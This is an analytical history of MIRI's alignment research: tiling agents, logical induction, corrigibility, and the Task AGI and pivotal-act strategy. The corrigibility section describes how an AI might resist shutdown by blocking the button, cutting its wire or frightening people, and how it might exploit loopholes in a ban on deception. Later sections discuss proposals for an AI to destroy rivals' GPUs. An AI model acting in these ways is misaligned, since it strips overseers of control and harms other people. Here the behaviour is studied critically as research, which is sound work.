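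Löb's theorem may not be an obstacle for a real AI, which would reason mostly with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, reported that many of the difficulties carried over to early probabilistic logics. Even if self-trust is not ruled out, someone would still have to prove that it is justified, and Armstrong did not.

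In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares mentioned that he had "stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem" while working on something else. According to a footnote, a paper would follow "soon. Or, at least, eventually," but it does not seem to have appeared. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport introduce the problem seven years later without mentioning any such solution, and *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) refers readers to work from 2013 and 2015. Without seeing his argument, nobody outside MIRI can tell whether Soares had solved the problem or how much his solution assumed.

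Demski and colleagues approach the matter from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. They say that one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Ordinary decision theories fail this test when applied to an agent's own future. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

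½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45.

Once the coin has landed heads, though, paying only loses money, so an agent that follows the usual theories would refuse. Such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss. An agent that follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has no such need, because it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned how the coin fell.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses in advance how it will respond to everything it might observe. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its reward depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the two are equally good. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and so never has to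 trust a later self. In another version, the agent decides case by case, as any real machine would, and the theorem requires what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent thinks its own decisions are good. They present these results as sketches and write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before anyone can draw practical advice from them. Twelve years after the obstacle was described, the central proof that the Friendly AI plan needed still existed only for very idealised agents.

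### The agenda of 2014

In MIRI's first full research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein asked how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals it is given, how to make it cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes, and how to specify good goals. Most of the problems they posed concerned reliability, which they thought offered the most questions researchers could start on right away.

Soares and Fallenstein took the history of computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. Nobody can build that player, because the tree is far too large, but programmers know from Shannon's description what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent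 description for general intelligence. They accepted that engineers might build a superintelligence without one, but doubted that anyone could align a machine built that way.

Some of the difficulties arise because an AI is part of the world it reasons about. Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal learning, the best that exists, treats the learner as watching a stream of data from outside its environment, but a real AI runs on hardware that it could damage or rewire. Its goals also have to refer to the world. Suppose that programmers tell an AI to make diamonds and define "diamond" as an arrangement of atoms. If the AI comes to describe the world in terms of quantum physics, it needs some way to determine which parts of the new description count as diamonds.

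Choice raises other difficulties, because an agent comparing its options must ask what would happen if it did something it will not do. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. But the copy will do whatever the agent does, so either both cooperate or both defect. Nobody had a general account of how to reason about such logical connections, especially when the opponent is only similar to the agent.

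Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky and others solved a special case in 2014, and this time Löb's theorem helped. In their setup, two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof of φ, the statement that both cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate, so □φ → φ is provable. By Löb's theorem, φ is then provable, so they do cooperate. A program that defects cannot exploit either of them. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extended the theorem to agents with limited memory and time.

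### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known mathematical result concerns uncertainty about logic. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably give a probability of 10% to the claim that it is a 7. But ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If the claim is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. Under the theory, an ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. This makes the theory a poor guide to an AI that must judge what a complicated program will do, since most of the AI's uncertainty will be of this kind.

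Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. For every sentence φ there is a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of a share today is 30 cents, the reasoner gives φ a probability of 30%. The other parts of the picture are:

- A theorem prover, which slowly adds to a list of proved statements.
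- Traders, which are programs that look at each day's prices and decide what to buy and sell. Only efficient programs count. On day *n*, a trader's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- A definition of exploitation. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some fixed bound.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. The main theorem is that, for any theorem prover, a computer program can produce such a market.

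This condition has many consequences, because traders can exploit any lasting mistake in the prices. Suppose shares in φ cost 50 cents and shares in "not φ" cost 30 cents. A trader can buy one of each for 80 cents and be sure of receiving $1, without knowing what φ means. Or suppose the market keeps charging 15 cents for claims of the form "the *n*th digit of π is a 7". A trader who sells these shares will have to pay out $1 about one time in ten, and so will make an average of 5 cents on each. If a price swings up and down forever, a trader can keep buying low and selling high. To avoid being exploited, the market must eventually correct all of these mistakes.

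Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner of this kind in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work. They designed logical inductors to be computable and hard to exploit, and the other ten properties followed. The prices settle down, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. The market learns to predict many theorems long before the prover reaches them. If the axioms leave a statement undecided, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1.

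Logical inductors also hold accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, which usually leads to paradox. Take the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable, since a low price would make the sentence true and a high one would make it false. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to change their orders smoothly as prices change, which guarantees a stable price. Because this avoids the paradox, a logical inductor can learn to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, a form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a purely logical reasoner. This self-trust does not solve the tiling problem, because a logical inductor only forms beliefs and has no goals to preserve or decisions to make.

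Garrabrant and colleagues describe their logical induction algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", with "abysmal runtime". It has to take account of an ever-growing collection of possible traders before it can set a price, and it can't choose which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees concern what happens eventually, and no program can calculate in general how long that will take. A logical inductor may therefore be badly wrong about any particular question for any finite time. This is a weakness in a theory meant for an AI that might have only one chance to rewrite itself safely. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their algorithm would be useful in the way Solomonoff's theory had been. Nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal learner, but its basic method of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in statistics and machine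 learning.

### A machine that accepts correction

A proof that an AI's goals will never change is desirable only if the goals are right. If the programmers specified them wrongly, the AI has the same reason to resist being corrected as it has to avoid corrupting its own goals. MIRI called an AI that does not resist correction "corrigible".

The simplest test case is a shutdown button. Programmers want an AI that does its work normally, shuts down if somebody presses the button, and otherwise leaves the button alone. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied this in a 2015 paper called *Corrigibility*. The obvious approach, rewarding the AI for shutting down when told to, can give it a reason to interfere with the button. Suppose it expects 100 units of value from carrying on with its work. If shutting down earns it 10, it does better by stopping people from reaching the button.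 If shutting down earns it 200, it does better by pressing the button itself or frightening someone into pressing it.

Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, sets the AI's reward for shutting down at exactly what it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no motive to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. It may cut the button's wire if the wire is in its way, and it may build other machines that have no button. "Corrigibility" (2015) found no proposal that met all its requirements and left the problem open.

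Soares and Fallenstein had already considered two other remedies. Penalizing the AI for deceiving people would give it a reason to look for ways to deceive that the definition of deception doesn't cover. An AI that was unsure about what is right could learn from people, but it would still resist changes to its learning method, even if that method was flawed. They wanted an AI that reasons as though it might be flawed in ways it cannot see, but nobody knew how to formalize that.

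### What was solved

Soares's 2018 update lists MIRI's conceptual progress. Together with the later papers, the list roughly shows how the agenda's main problems turned out.

| Problem | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from inside the world | How should a reasoner learn about a world that contains it? | Open |
| Identifying goals in a new world-model | What does "diamond" refer to when the physics changes? | Open |
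| Counterfactuals | What would happen if the agent did something else? | Partly solved, for special cases such as programs that read each other's code |
| Logical uncertainty | How probable is a claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted? | Largely solved in theory, with no usable algorithm |
| Trust in smarter successors | How can an agent approve a successor that it can't predict? | Partly solved for idealised agents; Soares's reported solution apparently unpublished |
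| Corrigibility | Why would an AI let people correct it? | Open, with utility indifference as a partial answer |
| Low impact | How can an AI do its job without changing much else? | Open |
| Learning what people value | How can an AI learn its operators' intentions and notice what its training left unclear? | Open |

MIRI made most of its progress on logic and decision theory, which would be useful for building any powerful reasoner. It made little progress on the problems that concern human beings directly, such as what they value and how they can correct a machine. Soares's list of MIRI's contributions includes an early statement of the corrigibility problem, but no solution to it and nothing on learning human values.

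### The 2016 review

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy evaluated this research. MIRI picked five recent results, somewhat favouring work by newer staff at the funder's request. Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei examined them, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran the funder's AI programme, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Everyone involved in the grant decision then met for a day to discuss it.

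The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. But the reviewer of a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, on getting proof-checking software to reason about itself, thought few computer scientists could have written it. Overall, Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years.

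Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It was unsure of its own judgement because few people were qualified to assess the work, and because Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early role in drawing attention to the alignment problem.

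In its response, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called most of the criticisms reasonable. But it pointed out that two papers the reviewers had thought unimportant led directly to logical induction. That result was one of the five, but no outside reviewer saw it, because MIRI had not yet written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. This is a good answer to the complaint about quality, since logical induction is a more substantial achievement than the two papers that led to it.

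This work is a weaker answer to the complaint about relevance. A theorem about preserving goals applies only to an AI whose goals somebody has written down, and training a neural network by gradient descent produces billions of numbers but no such statement. Soares and his colleagues replied in 2018 that they had never expected solutions to show directly how to build an aligned AI. They wanted to become less confused about ideas such as "alignment", which they called deconfusion, so that future developers could see the problem clearly. That is a reasonable aim for basic research, but it is much less than the 2008 plan had required, which was a machine that could prove its own rewrites correct.

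In 2017, Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. By then MIRI was starting a new research programme that relied much more on engineers.

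## How did the goal shrink to a limited AI for one decisive act, and who was to build it?

While MIRI's mathematicians worked on agent foundations, its leaders revised the plan their work was meant to serve. In 2011 the leaders still meant to build a Friendly AI that would look after the long-term future on its own judgement. The plan they published at the end of 2017 was for a far more limited AI with one urgent job, to help stop anyone else from causing a disaster. Under this plan, some other project might well build the AI.

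### From building Friendly AI to making sure AI goes well

Yudkowsky gave the original reasoning in a video that went online in 2011: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." Muehlhauser was less sure. When they updated MIRI's bylaws in early 2013, they compromised, as Muehlhauser explains in a footnote to MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). The new mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". Building such an intelligence "as necessary" came last, after research, raising awareness and giving advice.

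Muehlhauser hoped MIRI would never need to build Friendly AI itself, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit research organisation had much chance of being first. But he worried that the world's elites would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to finish the mathematics in time. He wrote that Yudkowsky still usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI.

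In the main text of the post, Muehlhauser argues for Friendly AI research, not for MIRI as the builder. He compares the first superintelligence to a probe launched towards star systems that will soon be out of reach forever, so only what is in the probe will ever matter. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested a more formal version of the argument, with the premise that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to make machine intelligence turn out well. Muehlhauser thought this premise was the most dubious and least explored. The case for MIRI building the AI itself needed that premise and several more.

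MIRI (2013) called Friendly AI "one promising approach" to the risks of AI in its strategy for the year, a much weaker claim than that someone has to build one. MIRI had spun off its rationality training as a separate organisation and given up the Singularity Summit. It was leaving more of the public outreach to institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it couldn't match, to concentrate on mathematics. Mathematicians can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one of MIRI's drafts within hours. MIRI planned small workshops at about $5,000 each and wasn't sure it would hire anybody. This was a cheap way to start on the theory, and it would have made sense whether MIRI meant to build the AI or to advise those who did.

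On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics to discuss MIRI's strategy. According to a summary that MIRI (2014) published, they were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky says that civilisation isn't handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He later adds that the work doesn't have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but that it does have to happen in a project that has taken the danger seriously from the start. He says he never had much hope of approaching a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing its staff some useful results.

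Steinhardt questioned whether safety had to be built in from the start. He thought that the more technical work was done in advance, the later developers could add safety. If he was right, MIRI could just advise the leading company. Yudkowsky's view implied that the builder had to be MIRI or an organisation that already thought much as MIRI did, and no AI project at the time came close to that.

### From a Sovereign to a Task AGI

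In April 2014, MIRI still described the core challenge as "the design of stably self-improving AIs with desirable goals" (MIRI 2014). The long-run aim was still a Sovereign guided by something like CEV.

The 2013 conversation contains a hint of the later plan. Yudkowsky thought a team might basically know what CEV looked like but not trust itself to get it right on the first try. It might then build a weaker AI with people supervising it. He said the team should use whatever power this gave it to get out of that situation, not to "optimize the galaxy".

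Yudkowsky was much less friendly to making a limited AI the goal. Karnofsky had suggested something like Google Maps, which works out a plan and leaves people to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky replied that wanting an AGI to do the planning without being a Sovereign was like wanting it to be "both blue and not blue". Suppose people ask such a machine to design a protein factory that will cure malaria. The design might include a small new AI, labelled as something like a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. People would build the factory anyway because they would want to cure malaria.

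Within a few years, Yudkowsky was recommending a limited AI as the one to build first. His account is in Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page on a website of explanatory articles for which he wrote at length about alignment. A Task AGI carries out a series of orders that come from people. Each order has a limited scope, so that the AI can finish it with a limited amount of effort. He gave these reasons why it might be easier to build than a Sovereign:

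- It can ask its users what they mean, before and during the task, provided that it notices when an order is ambiguous.
- It needs only enough power for the task, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Its tasks come to an end, inside some limited region of space and time.
- Its makers have less to explain. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything that people value.

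Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It would remain hard because an AI can pursue even a narrow goal too far. An AI scored on the number of pink cars would try to fill the universe with them. An AI that scores 1 if one particular car is pink and 0 otherwise has a narrower goal, but if it is 99% sure the car is pink, it can still raise its expected score from 0.99 to 0.9999 by repainting the car, building better sensors and guarding the garage. Its makers therefore also need "mild optimization", Yudkowsky's term for an AI not trying too hard, and nobody knew how to specify that.

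A Task AGI also has the disadvantage that its users keep giving it orders, so they are continually tempted to use it for themselves. A Sovereign mostly lacks this problem.

Paul Christiano, who was developing his own approach to alignment, argued in the comments that a Task AGI would gain little safety and be at a great disadvantage. If people had to make every important decision, it would soon fall far behind AIs that didn't wait for them. He asked Yudkowsky to start with a Task AGI that is safe when people supervise it, and then to replace most of the consultations with the AI's predictions of what people would say. The modified AI could cause a catastrophe only if the original would have caused one or if a prediction was wrong. Christiano expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, because even a weak model of people would predict that they don't want to be killed.

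Yudkowsky replied that an AI searching for plans people would approve might find one that would kill them but that they would approve by mistake. To him, getting an AI to make a burrito with few side effects seemed much easier than getting it to predict everything people would think about AIs making burritos. But by Christiano's own account, his machine gets its safety from the Task AGI it imitates, and nobody had a design for that either. Christiano's argument is about which kind of AI could compete, and it matters less if the first project has a long lead, as Yudkowsky assumed.

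In a discussion under *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy later suggested that a Task AGI might even be the harder of the two. She argued that what a given agent wants is a natural concept and probably has a fairly short mathematical description, while "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" does not, because "undesirable" covers a great deal of detail. Yudkowsky answered that humans don't come with a known list of wants. Asking them wouldn't settle the matter, since a dangerously intelligent AI could fool the people doing the judging.

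Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, gave what seems to me a better reason. The first project to learn how to build AGI would have perhaps a year or two before somebody else did, and he couldn't see anyone finishing CEV that quickly. A hurried CEV that was 95% right might also do much more harm than a 95% right strawberry machine, because it would shape everyone's future. A Task AGI would therefore be the better gamble if the work had to be rushed, though not necessarily easier to build. Bensinger said it might not be easier in every respect.

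### What the Task AGI was for

A safe but limited AI would not help much if another company released a dangerous one six months later. The Task AGI therefore had to do something large enough to remove that danger, which Yudkowsky called a pivotal act. As *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* recounts, he wrote the term up on Arbital in 2015, and it spread only after 2020. He defined pivotal acts as actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". His examples include:

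- scanning human brains and running them as software, at speeds closer to an AI's;
- making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today;
- preventing the creation of any hostile superintelligence, if only for a time;
- developing nanotechnology that leads directly to one of these.

*Pivotal act*, an entry in an online wiki, gives a more vivid example from 2021, in which an AI designs self-replicating nanomachines whose only function is to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. According to the entry, an AI that makes dramatic progress in proving theorems would not count, because it is unclear how anybody would use the theorems to end the danger. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers suggesting that a project could use AI to make billions of dollars. Her colleagues told her that a pivotal act had to be much bigger.

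### Reasoning backwards from a good future

MIRI combined these ideas in a strategy update at the end of 2017. It started from a good outcome, asked how that outcome would most likely come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do now.

1. Humanity eventually works out what a good long-run future would be and brings it about. Almost nobody can say anything definite about that future today, and anyone who rushed to fix it in place would probably make terrible mistakes.
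2. Before that, humanity needs a stable period in which to become wiser and learn how to align fully autonomous AIs.
3. The period can't be stable while any careless project might end the world, so someone first has to end the immediate danger.
4. Ending it will probably take a new technology.
5. The likeliest way to get that technology soon enough is to have a Task AGI do a small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
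6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI". "Minimal" applies to the AI's abilities and not to the effort spent on aligning it. Each extra ability would make alignment harder.
7. The builder needs a lead over its rivals and must be trustworthy, secretive and serious about alignment. It must also understand how its AI works, down to which problem each part is solving and how the parts interact.
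8. Few approaches to AGI allow that much understanding, so researchers have to steer towards the ones that do, well in advance.

MIRI placed its research at the last step. It hoped to become less confused about which designs people could understand and align, and to share what it learned with the leading developers. The AGI might come from "a small Silicon Valley startup" or a large multinational collaboration.

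In the 2004 plan, the first superintelligence would carry out CEV or something like it. In the new plan, this belonged to the first two steps on this list but would come last in time, after people had been able to think about it without a deadline. This answers one of the stronger complaints against the old plan, since a small team would no longer have to settle the whole future correctly on its first attempt.

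However, the method can't show that success is likely, because MIRI assumed a good outcome and then looked for the most plausible explanation of it. Every step in that explanation still had to happen, and step 8 was already in doubt. Companies were making rapid progress with deep learning, which produces networks that their makers mostly don't understand. MIRI wrote that it didn't expect most approaches to be alignable after the fact without delays of several years. If that was right and deep learning led to AGI, the plan was likely to fail before any project reached the pivotal act. MIRI's new research programme of 2017 tried to find another way to build an AI.

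### What counted as an adequate project

In November 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. His reply is the document that MIRI published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy*. Yudkowsky gave several grades for each requirement, though he said he tended to divide projects simply into adequate and inadequate. The lowest grade and the passing grade were roughly these:

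| Requirement | A token effort | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody with power over the project opposes the very idea of aligning AGI | Everyone up to the board understands the danger, and the board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if it tries to release the code |
| Research closure | Staff may keep some ideas secret, at a moderate cost to themselves | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
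| Operational security | Random people can't wander through the building | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Nobody talks openly about how great it would be to be dictator | Leaders are committed to something like CEV in the long run, and to not harming humanity in the short run |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely understand that an AI won't automatically do what they want | The technical lead can invent new and deep safety measures and has almost unlimited authority to apply them |
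| Resources | The project can attract further donors and good researchers | It is two years ahead of everyone else |

Yudkowsky thought the project needed both the lead and the secrecy because he expected a period of at least a year in which it would have an AGI but could not yet align it well enough for a pivotal act. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the AGI at full power and destroy the world. A leak of the main ideas would be nearly as bad, since a careless group could then, he guessed, build a dangerous version with a tenth of the labour. A careful project that merged with a less careful one would be only as secure as the weaker partner.

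He wrote that no project on Earth was adequate, or even close to being worth joining. He thought that DeepMind was the obvious candidate based on resources and that OpenAI did better safety research, but that neither had made any progress on alignment mindset. He also didn't want a government Manhattan Project, because the wrong people would control it.

The requirement for alignment mindset also makes the list hard to use. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not tell a project how to acquire it without relying on particular people. As things stood, he wrote, it "essentially has to go through trusting me or Nate Soares", with Christiano as a possible third. A company's directors would have had to give one of these men almost unlimited authority over their most valuable product because of an ability that, by Yudkowsky's own argument, they probably could not recognise. An ordinary board was unlikely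 to agree to this, even if Yudkowsky was right about how rare the ability was.

### Did MIRI mean to build it?

People who knew MIRI well still disagree about whether it meant to build the AI itself. The first version of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai's 2025 essay against the whole plan, described that plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world in service of reducing x-risks". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and wrote that in that time they had mainly been trying to make technical progress on alignment, to create a public field that could help, and to make the people who would take the big decisions saner. He said the pages about pivotal acts were advice to whoever ended up building AGI. He acknowledged that MIRI might have had other intentions during its years of secret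 research, a period he understood less well.

Taylor thought the talk of Task AGIs and pivotal acts at least encouraged others to consider taking over the world with an aligned AI, though she did not claim that MIRI was certainly planning to do so itself. But she found Muehlhauser's 2013 footnote, which Dai cited as evidence. After talking to both of them, Dai changed the disputed phrase to "MIRI's circa 2013 plan, to build a world-altering Friendly AI".

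The revised wording fits the documents fairly well. The tax forms, the 2011 video and *Creating Friendly AI* leave little doubt that the institute originally meant to build the AI and expected it to transform the world. In 2013 the leaders were divided, as Yudkowsky still had MIRI or something very similar in mind as the builder, while Muehlhauser hoped MIRI could avoid that role. The public strategy of 2017 supports Habryka, since MIRI appears in it as a source of ideas for other people's projects. Yudkowsky's private reply from the same months suggests a closer role, in which he or Soares would direct the technical work inside another organisation. He also wrote that with enough money he would probably start by hiring the OpenAI researchers who could pass his screening and founding a new organisation around them.

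None of these 2017 documents contains a plan for MIRI to build an AGI by itself, but none rules it out. The research that might settle the question was mostly secret.

### Objections to a single decisive act

Any organisation that plans to perform a pivotal act may make the world more dangerous before it has an AI to perform it with. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) argues that the side effects of being such an organisation might outweigh the benefits of the act, or prevent it from ever happening. For example, if a company intends to use its AGI to break into its competitors' computers or destroy their chips, competitors who suspect this have a reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate on safety, and a government that finds out has a reason to seize the company. Critch agrees that humanity needs to make a large change of course. He would rather see many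 institutions bring it about through a "pivotal process", which would be harder to coordinate but would involve less extreme risks.

Defenders of pivotal acts reply that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but that none exists, so the job will fall to whoever has the first AGI. They think those people should end the danger while deciding as little as possible about the future. Habryka also points out that the definition doesn't require force, and counts MIRI's present campaign for an international ban as an attempt at a pivotal act. His point doesn't answer Critch, who objects to one group acting alone, because a ban that many governments negotiate is much closer to what Critch recommends.

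Dai also argued in the 2025 discussion that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. According to Dai, Yudkowsky had actually chosen a different act, which he kept secret, but Dai thought it had similar problems.

In Yudkowsky's 2017 document, the first Task AGI would keep running after its first task. It would be too weak to defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anyone from ever building one. They would keep watching all other AGI work, with the power to stop it, and there would be what Yudkowsky called "a single effective veto point". If they wanted to do more with AGI, the safest way would be to give further tasks to the machine they already had.

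This would stop the race from restarting, but it would also make the pivotal act the beginning of a period of rule. The operators could forbid human enhancement, brain uploading or CEV itself, and Yudkowsky warned that a bad decision about any of these might ruin the future permanently. That is why he put so much weight on their commitment to the common good. It also makes Critch's objection more serious, because rival companies and governments would have to fear permanent subordination as well as a single act of sabotage. The plan gave them no way to remove the operators if that commitment failed.

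## What did the 2017–2020 research push attempt, and why did MIRI call it a failure?

In 2017 MIRI started looking for a different way to build AI that would let its builders understand and direct it. MIRI's strategy that year depended on a method like this, because whoever built the first Task AGI had to know how it worked. Over the next three years the institute hired engineers, more than tripled its spending and told the public very little about their work.

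### Why MIRI changed course

Part of the reason was that MIRI's senior staff now expected AGI somewhat sooner, as they reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published that April. The top AI groups had made AGI their stated goal, and money and talent were flowing into the field. MIRI was also struck by how little new theory DeepMind had needed to build AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. DeepMind used existing methods and a great deal of computing power, and within months the program went from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the strongest. This suggested that other problems might also need fewer breakthroughs than expected. But MIRI's researchers still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

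MIRI also had more money than it had planned for, partly because cryptocurrency prices were soaring. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), cryptocurrency made up 42% of the donations it received in 2017. One anonymous investor gave $1.01 million. MIRI had meant to grow slowly to 13 to 17 research staff and stay there. In December 2017, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring about ten more researchers within two years, most of them software engineers, and expected to have useful work for others after that.

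MIRI wanted the engineers to work on some new ideas from Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, the mathematician who had written the 2014 agenda with Soares. Fallenstein had begun a forerunner of the work in about 2015. Soares explained in 2018 that MIRI had only known how to speed up agent foundations with an unusual kind of mathematician. The new research involved building software to test ideas, so good engineers from many backgrounds could help. Applicants had to be as capable as a top Google programmer, but they didn't need "a 1-in-a-million test score or a halo of destiny", which was much closer to what Yudkowsky's early recruiting essay had asked for.

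The shorter timelines fit awkwardly with the research MIRI chose. MIRI had noted that if AGI came soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning, which seems like a reason to study neural networks. The institute had announced an agenda for doing so in 2016, but its main effort went into finding an alternative to gradient descent. Soares thought that an AGI built on the principles of current systems would be too opaque to align, even if researchers made those systems much more robust. He allowed that what MIRI learned might also apply to neural networks. If it didn't, then for the research to help, somebody had to discover the alternative and the leading developers had to adopt it before ordinary deep learning reached AGI.

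### Deconfusion

The new programme, like agent foundations, aimed at deconfusion, which Soares describes as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

One of Soares's examples is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give 8 = 0. He thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were similarly confused. In the late nineteenth century, Georg Cantor worked out how to compare infinite collections by pairing off their members. Adding eight members to an infinite collection doesn't change its size, and subtracting an infinite size from itself has no definite answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 isn't allowed. By the age of 20, Soares could think clearly about this without being as good a mathematician as Cantor. Once one person has cleared up a confusion,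 others can learn the result fairly easily.

His other main example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many of the facts, but he could only convey his intuitions through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and condensed it into a few equations that other physicists could use. Soares put MIRI at Faraday's stage and hoped it would reach Maxwell's before anyone built AGI.

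Soares illustrates the confusion with programs that play chess or Go. They won't take over the world, however much computing power they get, because they reason only about a board. Some of the dangers of AI seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares couldn't say exactly what that means. It doesn't require an accurate picture of the world, since a hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is still reasoning about the real world. If nobody can state the difference, it is hard to check whether a machine reasons about the real world, or to build one that reliably doesn't.

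The comparison with Faraday is too favorable to MIRI. Faraday's notes recorded experiments that others could repeat, such as producing an electric current by moving a magnet through a coil of wire, so they could see that he had found something real long before Maxwell explained it. Soares acknowledged that people would have to judge MIRI's new work "mostly via abstract arguments", with few demonstrations to support them.

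### What the engineers worked on

Soares named three themes. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimisation that could serve in place of gradient descent.

MIRI wanted a method as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easy to direct from the start. Gradient descent works on a huge range of problems because its users need only a neural network, data and a way to measure errors. They don't need to know how to solve the problem themselves, but they usually can't tell how the trained network solves it, and they can't be sure what it is aiming at. Soares compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who like video games and use birth control.

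The new method did not have to match gradient descent for speed or convenience. Soares wrote that it would not "sort cat pictures from non-cat pictures anytime soon", and he warned that many ways of trying to develop such a method are foolish or doomed. It was fair to accept weaker performance in early research, but somebody would eventually have had to make the method competitive, unless the project using it had a very long lead over its competitors.

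MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking. People could trace each step of many early AI programs because programmers wrote the facts and rules in symbols, but these programs worked poorly on messy tasks such as recognising a face. Neural networks work well on such tasks, but each step is arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Soares hoped for transparency without returning to the symbolic approach or ignoring the kind of processing that networks do, but he did not say what this would look like.

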